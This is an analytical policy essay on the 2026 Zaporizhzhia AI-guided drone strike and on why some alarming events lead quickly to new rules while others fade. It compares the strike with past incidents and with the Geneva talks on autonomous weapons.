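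The drone only narrowly fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that selects and attacks a target without a person choosing it. In the AI drones that both armies already used widely, a pilot picks the target and software takes over for the last stretch of the flight. This drone made the final choice of target itself, but only at a place that people had selected. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

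Some summaries get this distinction wrong. People selected the gas station, and the drone missed its target, but the AI-generated text of the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, an entry in its AI incident database, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station".

The evidence that the drone acted autonomously comes from Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators. It had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Drones that came down in the city carried cameras but had no antennas through which an operator could control them. These facts alone would prove little, since a drone can also fly to preset coordinates without a radio link. But the investigators also found a small commercial computer made by Nvidia, the American chip company. Its data was unencrypted, so they could see which types of target the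 developers had trained the drone to attack.

The weak point in the evidence is that the public has not seen the fatal drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site in exile, notes that the *Times* article does not show its wreckage. Officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that both contained its computers. This is good evidence that Russia was sending such drones to Zaporizhzhia, but the claim that one of them killed these three people depends on investigators who work for one side in the war. Their account is plausible, because Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July 6 and says that Russia had been testing the drones in the city since May.

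The fact-checking site Snopes reviewed the story in November and found no credible evidence that it was false, but gave no rating because it lacked primary evidence. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, takes "primary evidence" to mean confirmation from Russian forces, which is unlikely to come during the war. Ukraine could reduce the doubt further by letting independent experts examine the computer from the fatal drone.

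### Earlier killings of soldiers

Autonomous drones had probably killed people before. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones, programmed to attack without a link to an operator, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, but it did not say whether they killed anyone. A clearer case became public in June 2026. In *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, Wilkins relays a *New Scientist* interview with a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who said that a fully autonomous drone had killed soldiers at the front.

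*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an autonomous attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten drones attacked a field and killed at least two soldiers. They could attack whatever they identified in the area, so they had more freedom than the drone in Zaporizhzhia. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, therefore called the July strike only the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system had killed civilians.

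The strike is harder to present as an argument against the technology itself because a ban would also restrict Ukraine, whose civilians died and which is still developing such weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the *Times* in July that the country was testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. The first of the two reports was also about a Ukrainian weapon, which killed Russian soldiers. Birkland would expect two such reports within about three months to reinforce each other, but Ukraine's own use of the technology may have weakened that effect.

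### Why the news took seven weeks

The attack was publicly known, and Ukraine's emergency service published photographs of the damaged gas station, but only an investigation showed that the drone was unusual. The *Times* had a photographer with the investigators on July 24, so much of the delay came after reporters had seen a recovered drone. An adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky had also written on social media that Russia was testing self-targeting drones, but nobody had publicly connected the tests with any deaths.

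The strike therefore does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. Ukrainian commanders knew about the AI system weeks before the public did, and air strikes on Zaporizhzhia were not rare. The news was sudden for legislators in other countries, but the strike had happened seven weeks earlier, and the war had killed hundreds more civilians since then.

### Reactions from August to December

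The table includes developments that advocates might connect with the strike, although several had other causes.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the strike | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 12 | 37 | Ukraine's military intelligence reports finding the same type of Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile |
| August 24 | 49 | The *New York Times* publishes its report on the strike |
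| By August 25 | 50 | Senator Elizabeth Warren asks Nvidia's chief executive to testify |
| By September 12 | 68 | Anthropic reports that Russian developers used its model for drone software |
| November 13 | 130 | An opinion article uses the strike to call for a treaty |
| November 21 | 138 | A conference in Geneva agrees on further work on autonomous weapons |
| November 25 | 142 | Nvidia responds to renewed interest in its computers |
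| December 3 | 150 | Nvidia's chief executive testifies, mainly about China |

Senator Warren made what seems to be the only official demand on Nvidia in direct response to the story. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Reports that NVIDIA’s AI Computers Are Powering Moscow’s AI Drones*, she asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify before Congress and urged members to pass "bipartisan bills" to protect advanced technology. IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026) notes that she did not identify the computers or describe how they might have reached Russia.

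Warren was adding the strike and its three named victims to an existing complaint. In June 2025, more than a year earlier, Ukraine had published details of a similar Nvidia computer in another self-targeting Russian drone. RFE/RL's *US Lawmaker Wilson Flags Western Chips Still Flowing Into Russian, Iranian Drones* shows that Congress was already hearing about the problem in April.

Nvidia did not dispute that the computers were its own, but said that they were consumer products for students, developers and startups, that it did not sell them in Russia, and that resellers offered them widely. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the computer in the cruise missile dated from March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted exports to Russia. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 percent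 of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China. Nvidia's answer is therefore believable, but it also implies that the company has little control over whether its products end up in Russian weapons.

Huang did testify, 100 days after Warren's demand, but for a different reason. The Senate Banking Committee had called a hearing on export controls after reports that smugglers were getting Nvidia's most advanced chips into China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the opening statements by Warren and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, are about China. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) describes questions about chips reaching China, national security and Huang's relationship with President Trump. Huang appeared because both parties were concerned about chips reaching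 China, and that issue took up most of the hearing.

### Anthropic's report on drone software

In September Anthropic reported that Russian developers had used Claude to write software for swarms of attack drones. The *Guardian* covered the finding on September 12 in its daily briefing on the war. As with the hacking cases of 2025, the company discovered the misuse itself and chose to disclose it.

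There seems to be no public evidence linking this software to the drone in Zaporizhzhia. Readers could easily assume a link, for example because Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the *Guardian* item on Anthropic as a source for the three deaths, though he does not claim that Claude was involved.

The two cases also involve AI in different ways. A language model can help a programmer write code before a drone is built, while the drone in Zaporizhzhia carried a small image-recognition system that worked without an outside connection. Even if the same people had worked on both, Claude would not have been choosing targets. Anthropic can close a developer's account and look for similar users, but it cannot stop a drone that is already flying.

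### How long people paid attention

Nobody seems to have published a weekly count of news stories or searches about the strike. The closest is *A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I* (2026), a page from PULSE, a service that tracks how fast stories spread. PULSE found seven articles from seven outlets, all from the same day, and stopped updating the page about two days later.

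PULSE missed some coverage, including The Insider's article and IANS's report on Warren, both from August 25. Its count is too low to show how many people heard about the strike. But a burst of articles that mostly repeat one newspaper's investigation is likely to end quickly, because other reporters have nothing to add without access to the wreckage. The strike would also be missing from Igarashi and colleagues' data, because it became widely known so late.

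Interest returned in late November for reasons unrelated to Ukraine. Huang resigned on November 12 after reports about his personal conduct, but Nvidia later reappointed him. According to El-Balad's *Anne Applebaum* (2026), posts about Nvidia's computers in Russian drones spread on X, Facebook and Reddit after his return, which prompted the Snopes review and a new statement from Nvidia. In Eisensee and Strömberg's study, other news pushed disasters out of the evening bulletins, whereas here it revived an old story and shifted the focus to Nvidia. This helped people who wanted tighter control of chips more than people who cared mainly about autonomous weapons.

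### The decision in Geneva

Three days before the social media posts prompted Nvidia's statement, newspapers reported on the end of a conference of the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The conference had more power over autonomous weapons than any American committee, and its members had been discussing these weapons for 13 years.

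The conference was planned before the strike. Members review the convention about every five years, and in 2023 they had told a group of experts to prepare possible elements of an agreement in time for the 2026 meeting. Most governments had also already decided their positions. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against.

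Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the conference began on November 16 with Russia disputing the rights of observers. The main disagreement was whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s reporting, names seven countries that wanted to negotiate one within a year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. More than 100 states favoured a new law, but Russia and the United States opposed binding rules.

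The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On November 21, after negotiating all night, they agreed that experts should "elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. They did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

Journalists mostly described this as a failure. Bot Mutiny wrote that the treaty talks had collapsed, and Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) said efforts to set firm rules had stalled. That is slightly too harsh, because experts now have to write a text instead of a list of possible elements. But any member can still reject the text, and the members last restricted a type of weapon in the 1990s.

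Journalists differed over who was responsible for the failure to start formal treaty negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames opposition from both Russia and the United States.

The strike could have helped supporters by giving them a concrete example. Castellanos-Jankiewicz used it as one in an article published three days before the conference. He argued that the laws of war assume that a person decides on each attack, while the operators in Zaporizhzhia had "selected a target category, not a victim". Once a drone loses contact with its operator, only what people did before the launch can count as human control, and nobody may be able to check what the drone saw. He thought the experts' draft left this gap open and assigned no responsibility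 to the companies that build the systems. He wanted a binding treaty that would close the gap and make those companies responsible.

Other lawyers reply that existing law already makes commanders responsible for the weapons they launch. The Zaporizhzhia case partly supports them, because people sent an explosive drone to a gas station in a city, and a court could judge that decision without knowing how the drone picked its final target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument would be stronger for a weapon like the ones near Bakhmut, which could attack whatever they found in an area.

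There is also a case for putting more AI into weapons. Some experts told Kramer that a weapon able to assess what it is about to hit may be safer than an artillery shell or an unguided bomb, which cannot. Rights groups and the Red Cross oppose weapons that choose targets without human involvement, partly because software may fail to tell civilians from soldiers. The strike doesn't settle this disagreement, because the drone seems to have failed at steering and a simpler drone might have hit the same wall.

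A better example would probably not have changed the result. The governments that most needed persuading had vetoes. One of them was Russia, which was accused of the attack and would have had to accept a rule against a weapon it was testing in a war. After the Tokyo subway attack, Japan could ratify a chemical weapons treaty that diplomats had already finished, but negotiators in Geneva had no finished text and no date after which a treaty would take effect without the objectors.

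Supporters could still negotiate outside the convention. Governments frustrated by its consensus rule wrote separate treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined them. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way might be stricter, but it would not bind the countries most likely to use such weapons.

The American military had been investing in autonomous systems long before the strike, and in August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap ones within two years. Such a programme would not necessarily break any rule the experts in Geneva propose, since an armed force can use autonomous systems and still require a person to approve each target. But Peters and Hogwood found that work with a budget and staff tends to continue after public interest has moved on. The officers who run the programme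 will also have their own views on what the United States should sign.

### The faster response in Leipzig

A drone attack in Germany led to much more government action than the Zaporizhzhia strike, although it seems to have killed nobody. In early August, while the public still did not know what had caused the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, a drone carrying explosives disrupted flights at Leipzig airport. Investigators linked three drones to the incident. *Germany blames Moscow for Leipzig drone attack* (Thomas, 2026) reports that one of them apparently hit a Ukrainian Antonov aircraft without exploding.

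On September 1 Germany blamed Russia for the attack and said it would close the Russian consulate in Bonn and a cultural centre, restrict entry for Russian citizens and seek new EU sanctions. The government believed the attack was part of a long campaign to destabilise Europe, according to RFE/RL's *Germany Says Russia Behind 'Hybrid Attack' At Leipzig Airport*.

By early October, Germany was also equipping its eight largest airports to detect drones. Stanovych (2026), in *Germany accuses Russia of a drone bomb attempt at Leipzig*, explains that the air traffic control company's system monitors approach and departure routes for drones and alerts the police, who remain responsible for stopping them. Planning such a system usually takes longer than two months, so the attack may mainly have sped up a project that was already under way.

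Germany could take all of these steps except the EU sanctions without another government's agreement. The attack happened on its own territory and threatened passengers at one of its airports, and it already had the power to expel diplomats and buy equipment. It didn't have to establish whether AI had guided the drones, because closing a consulate and buying a detection system made sense either way. Drones had also struck Kuwait in March and the Romanian city of Galați in May, so German officials had reason to treat the Leipzig attack as part of a growing danger. The Zaporizhzhia strike killed three people, but most of the governments that might have made rules in response were not fighting in that war.

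## What separated the fast responses from the faded ones

The table lists the main cases in order of speed. Response time runs from the event, or the day it became public, until a national government or the EU adopted the first rule that changed what someone was required or allowed to do. Some events appear more than once because they led to several measures. "Ready-made" means that a proposal or a similar scheme existed beforehand. The opposition ratings are rough judgments based on who lobbied, voted or sued against the measure.

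| Event and measure | Days to first binding rule | Who made it | Ready-made? | Who bore the cost | Opposition | Does the rule survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christchurch, guns (2019) | 6 (order), 26 (ban) | Ministers, then parliament | Yes | Gun owners, taxpayers | Weak | Yes |
| Grok images, Britain (2026) | About 15 | Ministers | Yes | People who make the images | Weak | Yes |
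| Tokyo subway, Japan (1995) | 16 (treaty law), 32 (sarin ban) | Parliament | Yes | Chemical companies, government | Weak | Yes |
| New Hampshire robocall (2024) | 18 | FCC | Yes | Callers | Weak | Yes |
| Christchurch, video, Australia (2019) | 20 | Parliament | No | Internet companies | Moderate | Yes |
| Colonial Pipeline, pipelines (2021) | 20 | TSA | Yes | Pipeline operators | Moderate | Yes, renewed yearly |
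| Tylenol, packaging (1982) | 36 | FDA | No | Manufacturers, shoppers | Weak | Yes |
| September 11, Patriot Act (2001) | 45 | Congress | Yes | People under surveillance | Weak | Mostly |
| Caracas, American counter-drone law (2018) | 62 | Congress | Yes | Drone pilots | Weak | Yes, after a lapse |
| Gatwick, exclusion zone (2018) | 84 | Ministers | Yes | Drone pilots | Weak | Yes |
| Grok images, EU (2026) | About 190 | EU legislators | No | Makers of image software | Weak | Yes |
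| Anthrax letters, laboratories (2001) | About 250 | Congress | Yes | Laboratories | Weak | Yes |
| Equifax, free credit freezes (2017) | About 260 | Congress | Yes | Credit bureaus | Weak | Yes |
| White House drone, registration (2015) | 322 | FAA | No | Drone owners | Weak | Struck down, then restored |
| Oklahoma City, terrorism law (1995) | About 370 | Congress | Yes | Mainly prisoners | Moderate | Yes |
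| New Jersey drone sightings (2024) | About 400 | Congress | Yes | Taxpayers | Moderate | Yes, until 2031 |
| Las Vegas, bump stocks (2017) | About 450 | ATF | No | Owners of bump stocks | Strong | No, struck down |
| Taylor Swift images (2024) | About 480 | Congress | Yes | Platforms, people who post images | Weak | Yes |
| Oklahoma City, pathogens (1995) | About 550 | Health department | No | Laboratories | Weak | Yes |
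| Tokyo subway, American treaty law (1995) | About 1,300 | Congress | Yes | Chemical companies | Strong | Yes, but narrower |
| September 11, chemical plants (2001) | About 2,000 | Congress, then DHS | Yes | Chemical companies | Strong | No, expired |
| Morris worm (1988) | None until 1994 | Congress | Yes | Hackers | Weak | Yes |
| Matsumoto (1994) | None before the Tokyo attack | – | Yes | Chemical companies | Weak | – |
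| Oklahoma City, fertiliser (1995) | None after 31 years | – | No | Dealers, farmers | Moderate | – |
| Columbine, federal gun control (1999) | None | – | Yes | Gun owners | Strong | – |
| Colonial Pipeline, other industries (2021) | None after 5 years | – | Yes | Over 300,000 organisations | Moderate | – |
| Zaporizhzhia (2026) | None after 152 days | – | No | Armed forces | Strong | – |

### Deaths, causes and competing news

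The death toll poorly predicts how fast governments respond. New Zealand restricted guns six days after a terrorist killed 51 people, but the New Hampshire robocall injured nobody and the FCC ruled on it in 18 days. The Las Vegas attack was the deadliest mass shooting in modern American history, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court strikes down bump stock ban* (2024), yet ATF took about 15 months to issue a rule banning bump stocks.

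The same is true of events that were not misuse. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by the research group AI Impacts, rates past alarms by how much harm they did and how relevant they were to the policy that followed. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, harmed nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops. Yet her birth contributed to a sharp rise in European opposition to those crops, which led to an effective moratorium in the EU. The theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory had led to no significant policy change by the end of 2023, although the pandemic killed millions. AI Impacts says it did not research every example thoroughly.

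A clear cause helps, but governments can act without one. After the Tylenol murders, the FDA knew how the poisoner had worked but not who it was. After Gatwick, ministers extended the exclusion zone although nobody had proved there was a drone. In Las Vegas, by contrast, people understood within days how the gunman had fired so quickly, and the rule still took more than a year. Officials seem to need a widely accepted explanation, but it doesn't have to name a culprit or even be right.

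Competing news probably delayed some responses. The Oklahoma City bombing drew Congress's attention away from chemical weapons a month after the Tokyo attack. But the first anthrax letters went out a week after September 11, when the attacks dominated the news, and Congress still tightened the laboratory rules within nine months. Other news takes attention from a measure when it concerns a different danger, but it can evidently help when the danger is similar.

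### Ready-made measures, opposition and the power to act

The table only modestly supports the emphasis that writers on policy windows put on ready-made measures. Eight of the ten measures that governments adopted within 100 days were ready-made, compared with 11 of the other 17. Australia's parliament wrote its law on violent videos in 20 days with no earlier draft. A finished draft saves time only if somebody with the power to adopt it wants to. A bill against computer viruses already existed when Robert Morris released his worm, but it never became law.

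The clearest pattern is that strong opposition went with delay. All five measures that met strong opposition either took more than a year or have not produced a rule. The closest to an exception is the American ratification of the chemical weapons treaty, which succeeded against determined opponents once the Senate faced a deadline. But weak opposition did not guarantee speed. Hardly anyone defended sexual deepfakes, and Congress still took 16 months to pass a law against them.

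Among measures that few people opposed, legal power explains much of the difference in speed. The seven fastest came from American agencies or from ministers and parliaments in other countries. Congress's fastest law, the Patriot Act, took 45 days. But those with legal power also need a reason to use it. DHS has had an explicit duty to regulate fertiliser sales since 2007 and still hasn't finished the rule.

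Weak legal authority seems to threaten a rule's survival more than its speed. ATF's ban on bump stocks took effect in March 2019 and lasted more than five years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Invalidates the ATF's Bump-Stock Ban* (2024) notes that several federal appeals courts had declined to block it, so the legal weakness was less obvious then than it looks now. ABC News' *What to know about bump stocks and the Supreme Court ruling* reports that Mark Chenoweth, whose group brought the successful case, said the group would not have sued if Congress had passed the ban.

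### Several measures after one event

Comparing measures that followed the same event is more informative than comparing different events, because the deaths and the initial publicity are the same.

After Christchurch, New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons in 26 days but took 15 months to create a register of all firearms. The New Zealand Government's *A New Firearms System Focused On Safety* says successive governments had failed to deliver one since Thomas Thorp's review first recommended it in the 1990s. The register affected every licensed owner, not only people with the banned weapons. Parliament also allowed more time for public comment on the register bill, which accounts for some of the delay.

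Japan's response to the subway attack was similarly uneven. It banned sarin, which few people needed, more than four years before it passed a surveillance law that many worried would give the state power over religious groups. *Japan OKs Laws To Restrain Cult* (Associated Press, 1999) describes how the surveillance law required Aum to report on its activities every three months and admit inspectors to its premises.

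After the Oklahoma City bombing, the pathogen rule took effect while the fertiliser rule stalled, even though the bombers had used fertiliser. How many people a measure would burden mattered more than how relevant it was to the attack.

A narrow target is not always an advantage, though. The Patriot Act passed quickly despite its breadth, while the narrow ban on bump stocks was slow. Speed seems to depend on whether the people who bear the burden know about it in advance and are organised. Most people whom the Patriot Act might affect had no reason to expect that it would, and shoppers who paid a cent or two more for a sealed bottle had no reason to lobby. Gun owners, by contrast, already had a powerful association.

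### Matsumoto and Tokyo

Aum's two sarin attacks in Japan are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because the cult, the poison and the gap in Japanese law were the same both times. Japan adopted no rule in the 266 days between the attacks, then adopted its first law 16 days after the second.

Japan had signed the chemical weapons treaty before either attack, so having a measure ready can't explain the difference in response. The number of deaths can't explain much of it either. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's domestic intelligence agency (PSIA), counts 8 deaths in Matsumoto and 13 in Tokyo. The number of injured people differed far more, with 140 in Matsumoto and more than 5,800 in Tokyo, according to PSIA figures based on who received compensation. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*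 (1995) puts the Matsumoto figure at more than 500, which still leaves Tokyo with about ten times as many.

People also explained the two attacks differently. In Matsumoto the police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, who had called for help 29 minutes before the next victim did, according to The Japan Times (2014). Some outside experts had a better explanation, including Kyle Olson, who in January 1995 described Matsumoto as a terrorist rehearsal and predicted that the next attack would be in the Tokyo subway. His warning led to no new law. Within days of the subway attack, the public and the police focused on Aum.

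Competing news may have contributed to the delay. Just over two weeks after the newspaper report of sarin traces near an Aum compound, an earthquake in Kobe killed more than 6,000 people.

The place mattered too, because many government officials used the station where the poisoned trains converged.

The alarm also continued after the Tokyo attack, according to the Senate subcommittee's chronology. On March 30 a gunman shot the head of the national police. On April 15 more than 20,000 extra police were on duty in Tokyo because of a rumour that Aum's leader had predicted a disaster. On April 19, the day the Diet passed the sarin ban, an unidentified gas sickened more than 500 people around a station in Yokohama, though the man police later arrested did not belong to Aum. Legislators were responding to what looked like a campaign of attacks. The comparison can't separate the effect of this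 continued alarm from the effects of the number of injuries, the identification of the correct suspect or the location, because all four changed together.

### Two checklists for warning shots

People who work on AI governance have drawn up checklists of what an alarming event needs in order to change policy. One, on international agreements, draws on accidents and scientific discoveries and lists five conditions: an existing institution that governments trust, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and a ready-to-use solution.

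Three cases illustrate it:

- **Three Mile Island, 1979.** The accident did no harm abroad and exposed faults that the United States could fix alone, so no treaty followed. But the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants, and this became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl.
- **Chernobyl, 1986.** Radioactive fallout spread across Europe, and workers at a Swedish plant detected it before Moscow admitted the accident. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had both engineers and treaty lawyers. Within five months governments had agreed on two treaties, one on warning other countries and one on helping them.
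- **The ozone hole, 1985.** Scientists had argued since 1974 that chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers had resisted regulation. By the time of the Montreal Protocol in 1987, DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had developed profitable substitutes and supported controls.

People can easily give an event too much credit in such cases. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, the framework for the Montreal Protocol, in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. AI Impacts nevertheless lists the convention as a result of the hole.

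The checklist fits the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons fairly well. The talks had an institution, but neither a finished text nor governments with compatible interests. The checklist fits the American ratification of the chemical weapons treaty less well, because the harm in Tokyo did not cross a border. Harm that crosses a border may better explain why governments start negotiating than why they accept an existing text.

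States also agree more easily on how to respond to accidents than to attacks. The Soviet Union did not want another Chernobyl, and it gave up little by promising to warn its neighbours. To join a treaty, a state accused of an attack has to give up a weapon it wants. A checklist based on accidents will therefore probably make the prospects for a treaty look better than they are when a state has misused a technology.

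The other checklist, published in 2026, covers events that might persuade governments to halt work on superintelligent AI. Such an event must be plausible, vivid, sudden and unexpected, and it must happen early enough to matter. People must blame AI for it and then turn against further AI development, and a workable response must be available.

Many of the fast responses followed a sudden event, but some AI laws can pass without one, as California's law on frontier models did. The condition about blame rightly requires only that people *believe* AI was responsible. Gatwick and New Jersey show that governments will act on unconfirmed beliefs about drones.

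Of the conditions, hostility to the technology was the least evident in the misuse cases. After the Tylenol murders, people still wanted painkillers, but ones they could trust. Drone scares led to more equipment for the police and did not halt drone development. Backlash matters more when a government gives up a technology altogether. AI Impacts notes that Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum that followed Chernobyl, and that Germany decided to close its own after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. So governments can adopt a narrow rule without a backlash, but they probably need one to halt a technology. No misuse event in the table led a government to stop developing a technology.

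### How much the comparison can support

The table over-represents famous events, partly because a law makes an event more famous. Aum killed 27 people in more than a dozen attacks, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. One was a murder in Osaka in December 1994 with another nerve agent, VX. Aum had also released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993, which its members admitted only after the subway attack. Few lists of famous misuse events would include either. The table therefore can't show how often misuse leads to a rule, and it probably makes this look more common than it is.

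The number of days can also mislead, because it partly depends on how far a proposal had got before the event. Work on the American counter-drone law, the robocall ruling and Japan's treaty law, three of the ten fastest measures, had begun before the events that seem to have prompted them. All three might have come at about the same time anyway.

A rule passed quickly may still be a poor one. Shoko Egawa, a journalist who investigated Aum, complained in WWRN's *Japan's leaders learned little from '95 gas attack, some say* that the authorities had concentrated on solving the crime and had not prepared for another catastrophe. Some lawyers who had fought the cult thought Japan had needed police willing to use existing laws against a religious group more than it had needed new laws. But IPPNW (2023), a physicians' organisation, points out that laws against making chemical weapons let the police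 investigate before anyone uses one. The lawyers and IPPNW could both be right, since a new offence is useful only if the police enforce it.

The factors also occur together. The robocall ruling was narrow, cheap, almost unopposed and within the FCC's existing powers, so nobody can tell which of these made it fast. With 27 measures and seven factors, no statistical method could reliably separate their effects.

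These problems weaken the finding about opposition the least. If people mainly remember events that led to laws, the table should contain too many victories over strong opponents, yet none of those victories was quick. Hindsight could still bias this finding, because opposition to a failed measure tends to look stronger afterwards. The finding that it matters who bears the cost is also fairly secure, since the pattern appears among measures that followed the same event. The evidence on how legal power affects speed is good, but it can't explain why some officials never use the power they have. The table supports no firm conclusion about deaths or competing news, because events that other news crowded out are unlikely to be in it.

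Fast rules also seem to last, though this is less certain. All ten measures that governments adopted within 100 days survive in some form, while two slower ones, the bump-stock ban and the chemical-plant programme, do not. But the British order on deepfakes is less than a year old, and the table leaves out the short-lived American restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model because nobody was known to have misused the model.

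## What advocates of AI measures can and cannot build on a drone attack

Advocates who want to cite a drone attack should first check how relevant their measure is to it. One test is whether the measure would have prevented the attack, limited the harm, or exposed the people responsible, before or after they acted. Governments often skip this test. After Gatwick, Britain widened the no-fly zone around its airports, although flying over a runway was already illegal. Advocates outside government are less able to skip it, because an informed opponent will quickly point out that a measure has little to do with the attack.

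A measure can fail the test and still be a good idea. Failing only means that this particular attack is weak evidence for it.

### Five measures and two attacks

The Zaporizhzhia strike was an act of war, so it helps to compare it with a crime in a country at peace. Suppose a man acting alone uses a drone to attack an open-air concert in an American city, killing four people. He bought the drone and a small AI computer online, and a commercial chatbot helped him write software that guides the drone without a radio link.

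| Measure | Zaporizhzhia | Invented concert attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counter-drone authority | No effect, since Ukraine's forces already had it | Could limit the harm if trained and equipped officers are present |
| Controls on resale of small AI computers | Might expose suppliers | Might help police identify the attacker afterwards |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Little effect unless Russia accepts them | Almost none |
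| Misuse monitoring by AI developers | No known link | Might expose the plan beforehand |
| Safety duties for frontier models | None | Almost none |

Ukraine's air defences needed no new permission to shoot the drone down, and jamming would have done little against a drone with no radio link. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone could navigate by sight, using stored images of the terrain. The strike therefore supports placing more guns and interceptors near likely targets.

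In the United States, the SAFER SKIES Act has already closed most of the legal gap. Fox Rothschild's *counter drone technology coming to your town* (2026) notes that the Act specifically covers venues for large public gatherings. Putting the law into practice has been harder. sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026) describes a waiver that let companies sell approved counter-drone devices, and police use them, before normal FCC authorisation.

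Training is also scarce. Walsh (2026), in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*, reports that 29 governors wrote to the Justice Department, the Pentagon and the FBI in October to ask for more places at the FBI's training centre. They also asked for regional courses, to cut police forces' travel costs and officers' time away from work. After the concert attack, an advocate who demanded new police powers would mostly be asking for what Congress granted in 2025. Equipment that can stop a drone with no radio link and more training places would do more good.

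Controls on small AI computers would be hard to enforce. The Insider reports that the Nvidia computer costs several hundred dollars and that the company says it cannot track each one after the sale. Requiring distributors to record serial numbers and check large orders would help investigators trace a computer found in wreckage to whoever diverted it. This probably wouldn't have stopped the strike, since Russian developers could have used more intermediaries or switched manufacturers. In the concert case, a seller would have no reason to suspect a man who buys one computer. The paperwork would mainly burden students and robotics companies, much as a fertiliser register would burden farmers.

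These computers are different from the advanced chips that companies use to train large models in data centres. Tighter export controls on those chips may be wise, but they wouldn't have kept a cheap consumer computer out of this drone.

A treaty requiring a person to approve each target would have forbidden part of what the Zaporizhzhia drone did, if Russia had joined and obeyed it. A treaty would add almost nothing in the case of the concert attack, because murder is already a crime. Countries could also make it an offence to own an autonomous weapon, as Japan did with sarin. But unlike sarin, drones that can follow a person have many lawful owners.

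Misuse monitoring is the AI measure that best fits the concert attack. If the man told the chatbot what he was planning, the company could notice and call the police, as OpenAI could have done before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. If he was careful, his questions might look like those of someone building a drone to film a bicycle race. He could also avoid monitoring by running a downloaded model on his own computer.

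### Why the link to frontier models is weak

The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone was small enough to run on a computer that fits in a hand. California's law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than an image-recognition system for a drone needs. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and neither attack came close to either threshold.

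The chatbot in the concert case gave ordinary programming help. It might well be a frontier model, but older and smaller models can give the same help. Legislators could lower the thresholds to cover such help, but companies would then have to treat a great many hobbyists and engineers as suspects.

The link would be much stronger if an attack depended on something only the most capable models could do. For example, an AI agent might plan an attack by hundreds of drones and direct them with little human help. A requirement to check models for that ability before release could then pass the test, and so could a requirement to report an earlier, failed attempt.

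The Zaporizhzhia strike indirectly supports the argument that some controls on frontier AI have to come before release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that exported chips, like open models, may be impossible to recall, and Nvidia's untraceable computers illustrate this. An advocate can fairly cite the strike as an example, but it doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous enough to need such controls.

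### The Iraq War as a precedent

Some people who work on AI risk think the fit test is too modest, because a shock can empower people whose proposals go far beyond the direct remedy. Their main example is the invasion of Iraq after September 11.

When George W. Bush ran for president in 2000, he promised a "humble" foreign policy and criticised the use of American troops for nation-building. In his administration, the officials who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein were one faction among several. Some of them had belonged to or supported the Project for the New American Century, a think tank that had argued for removing Saddam since the late 1990s. Iraq had not carried out the September 11 attacks, but the attacks made officials afraid of something worse, such as terrorists with smallpox, and the faction already had a plan that seemed to address this fear. Congress authorised the war 13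 months after the attacks, and the invasion began five months later.

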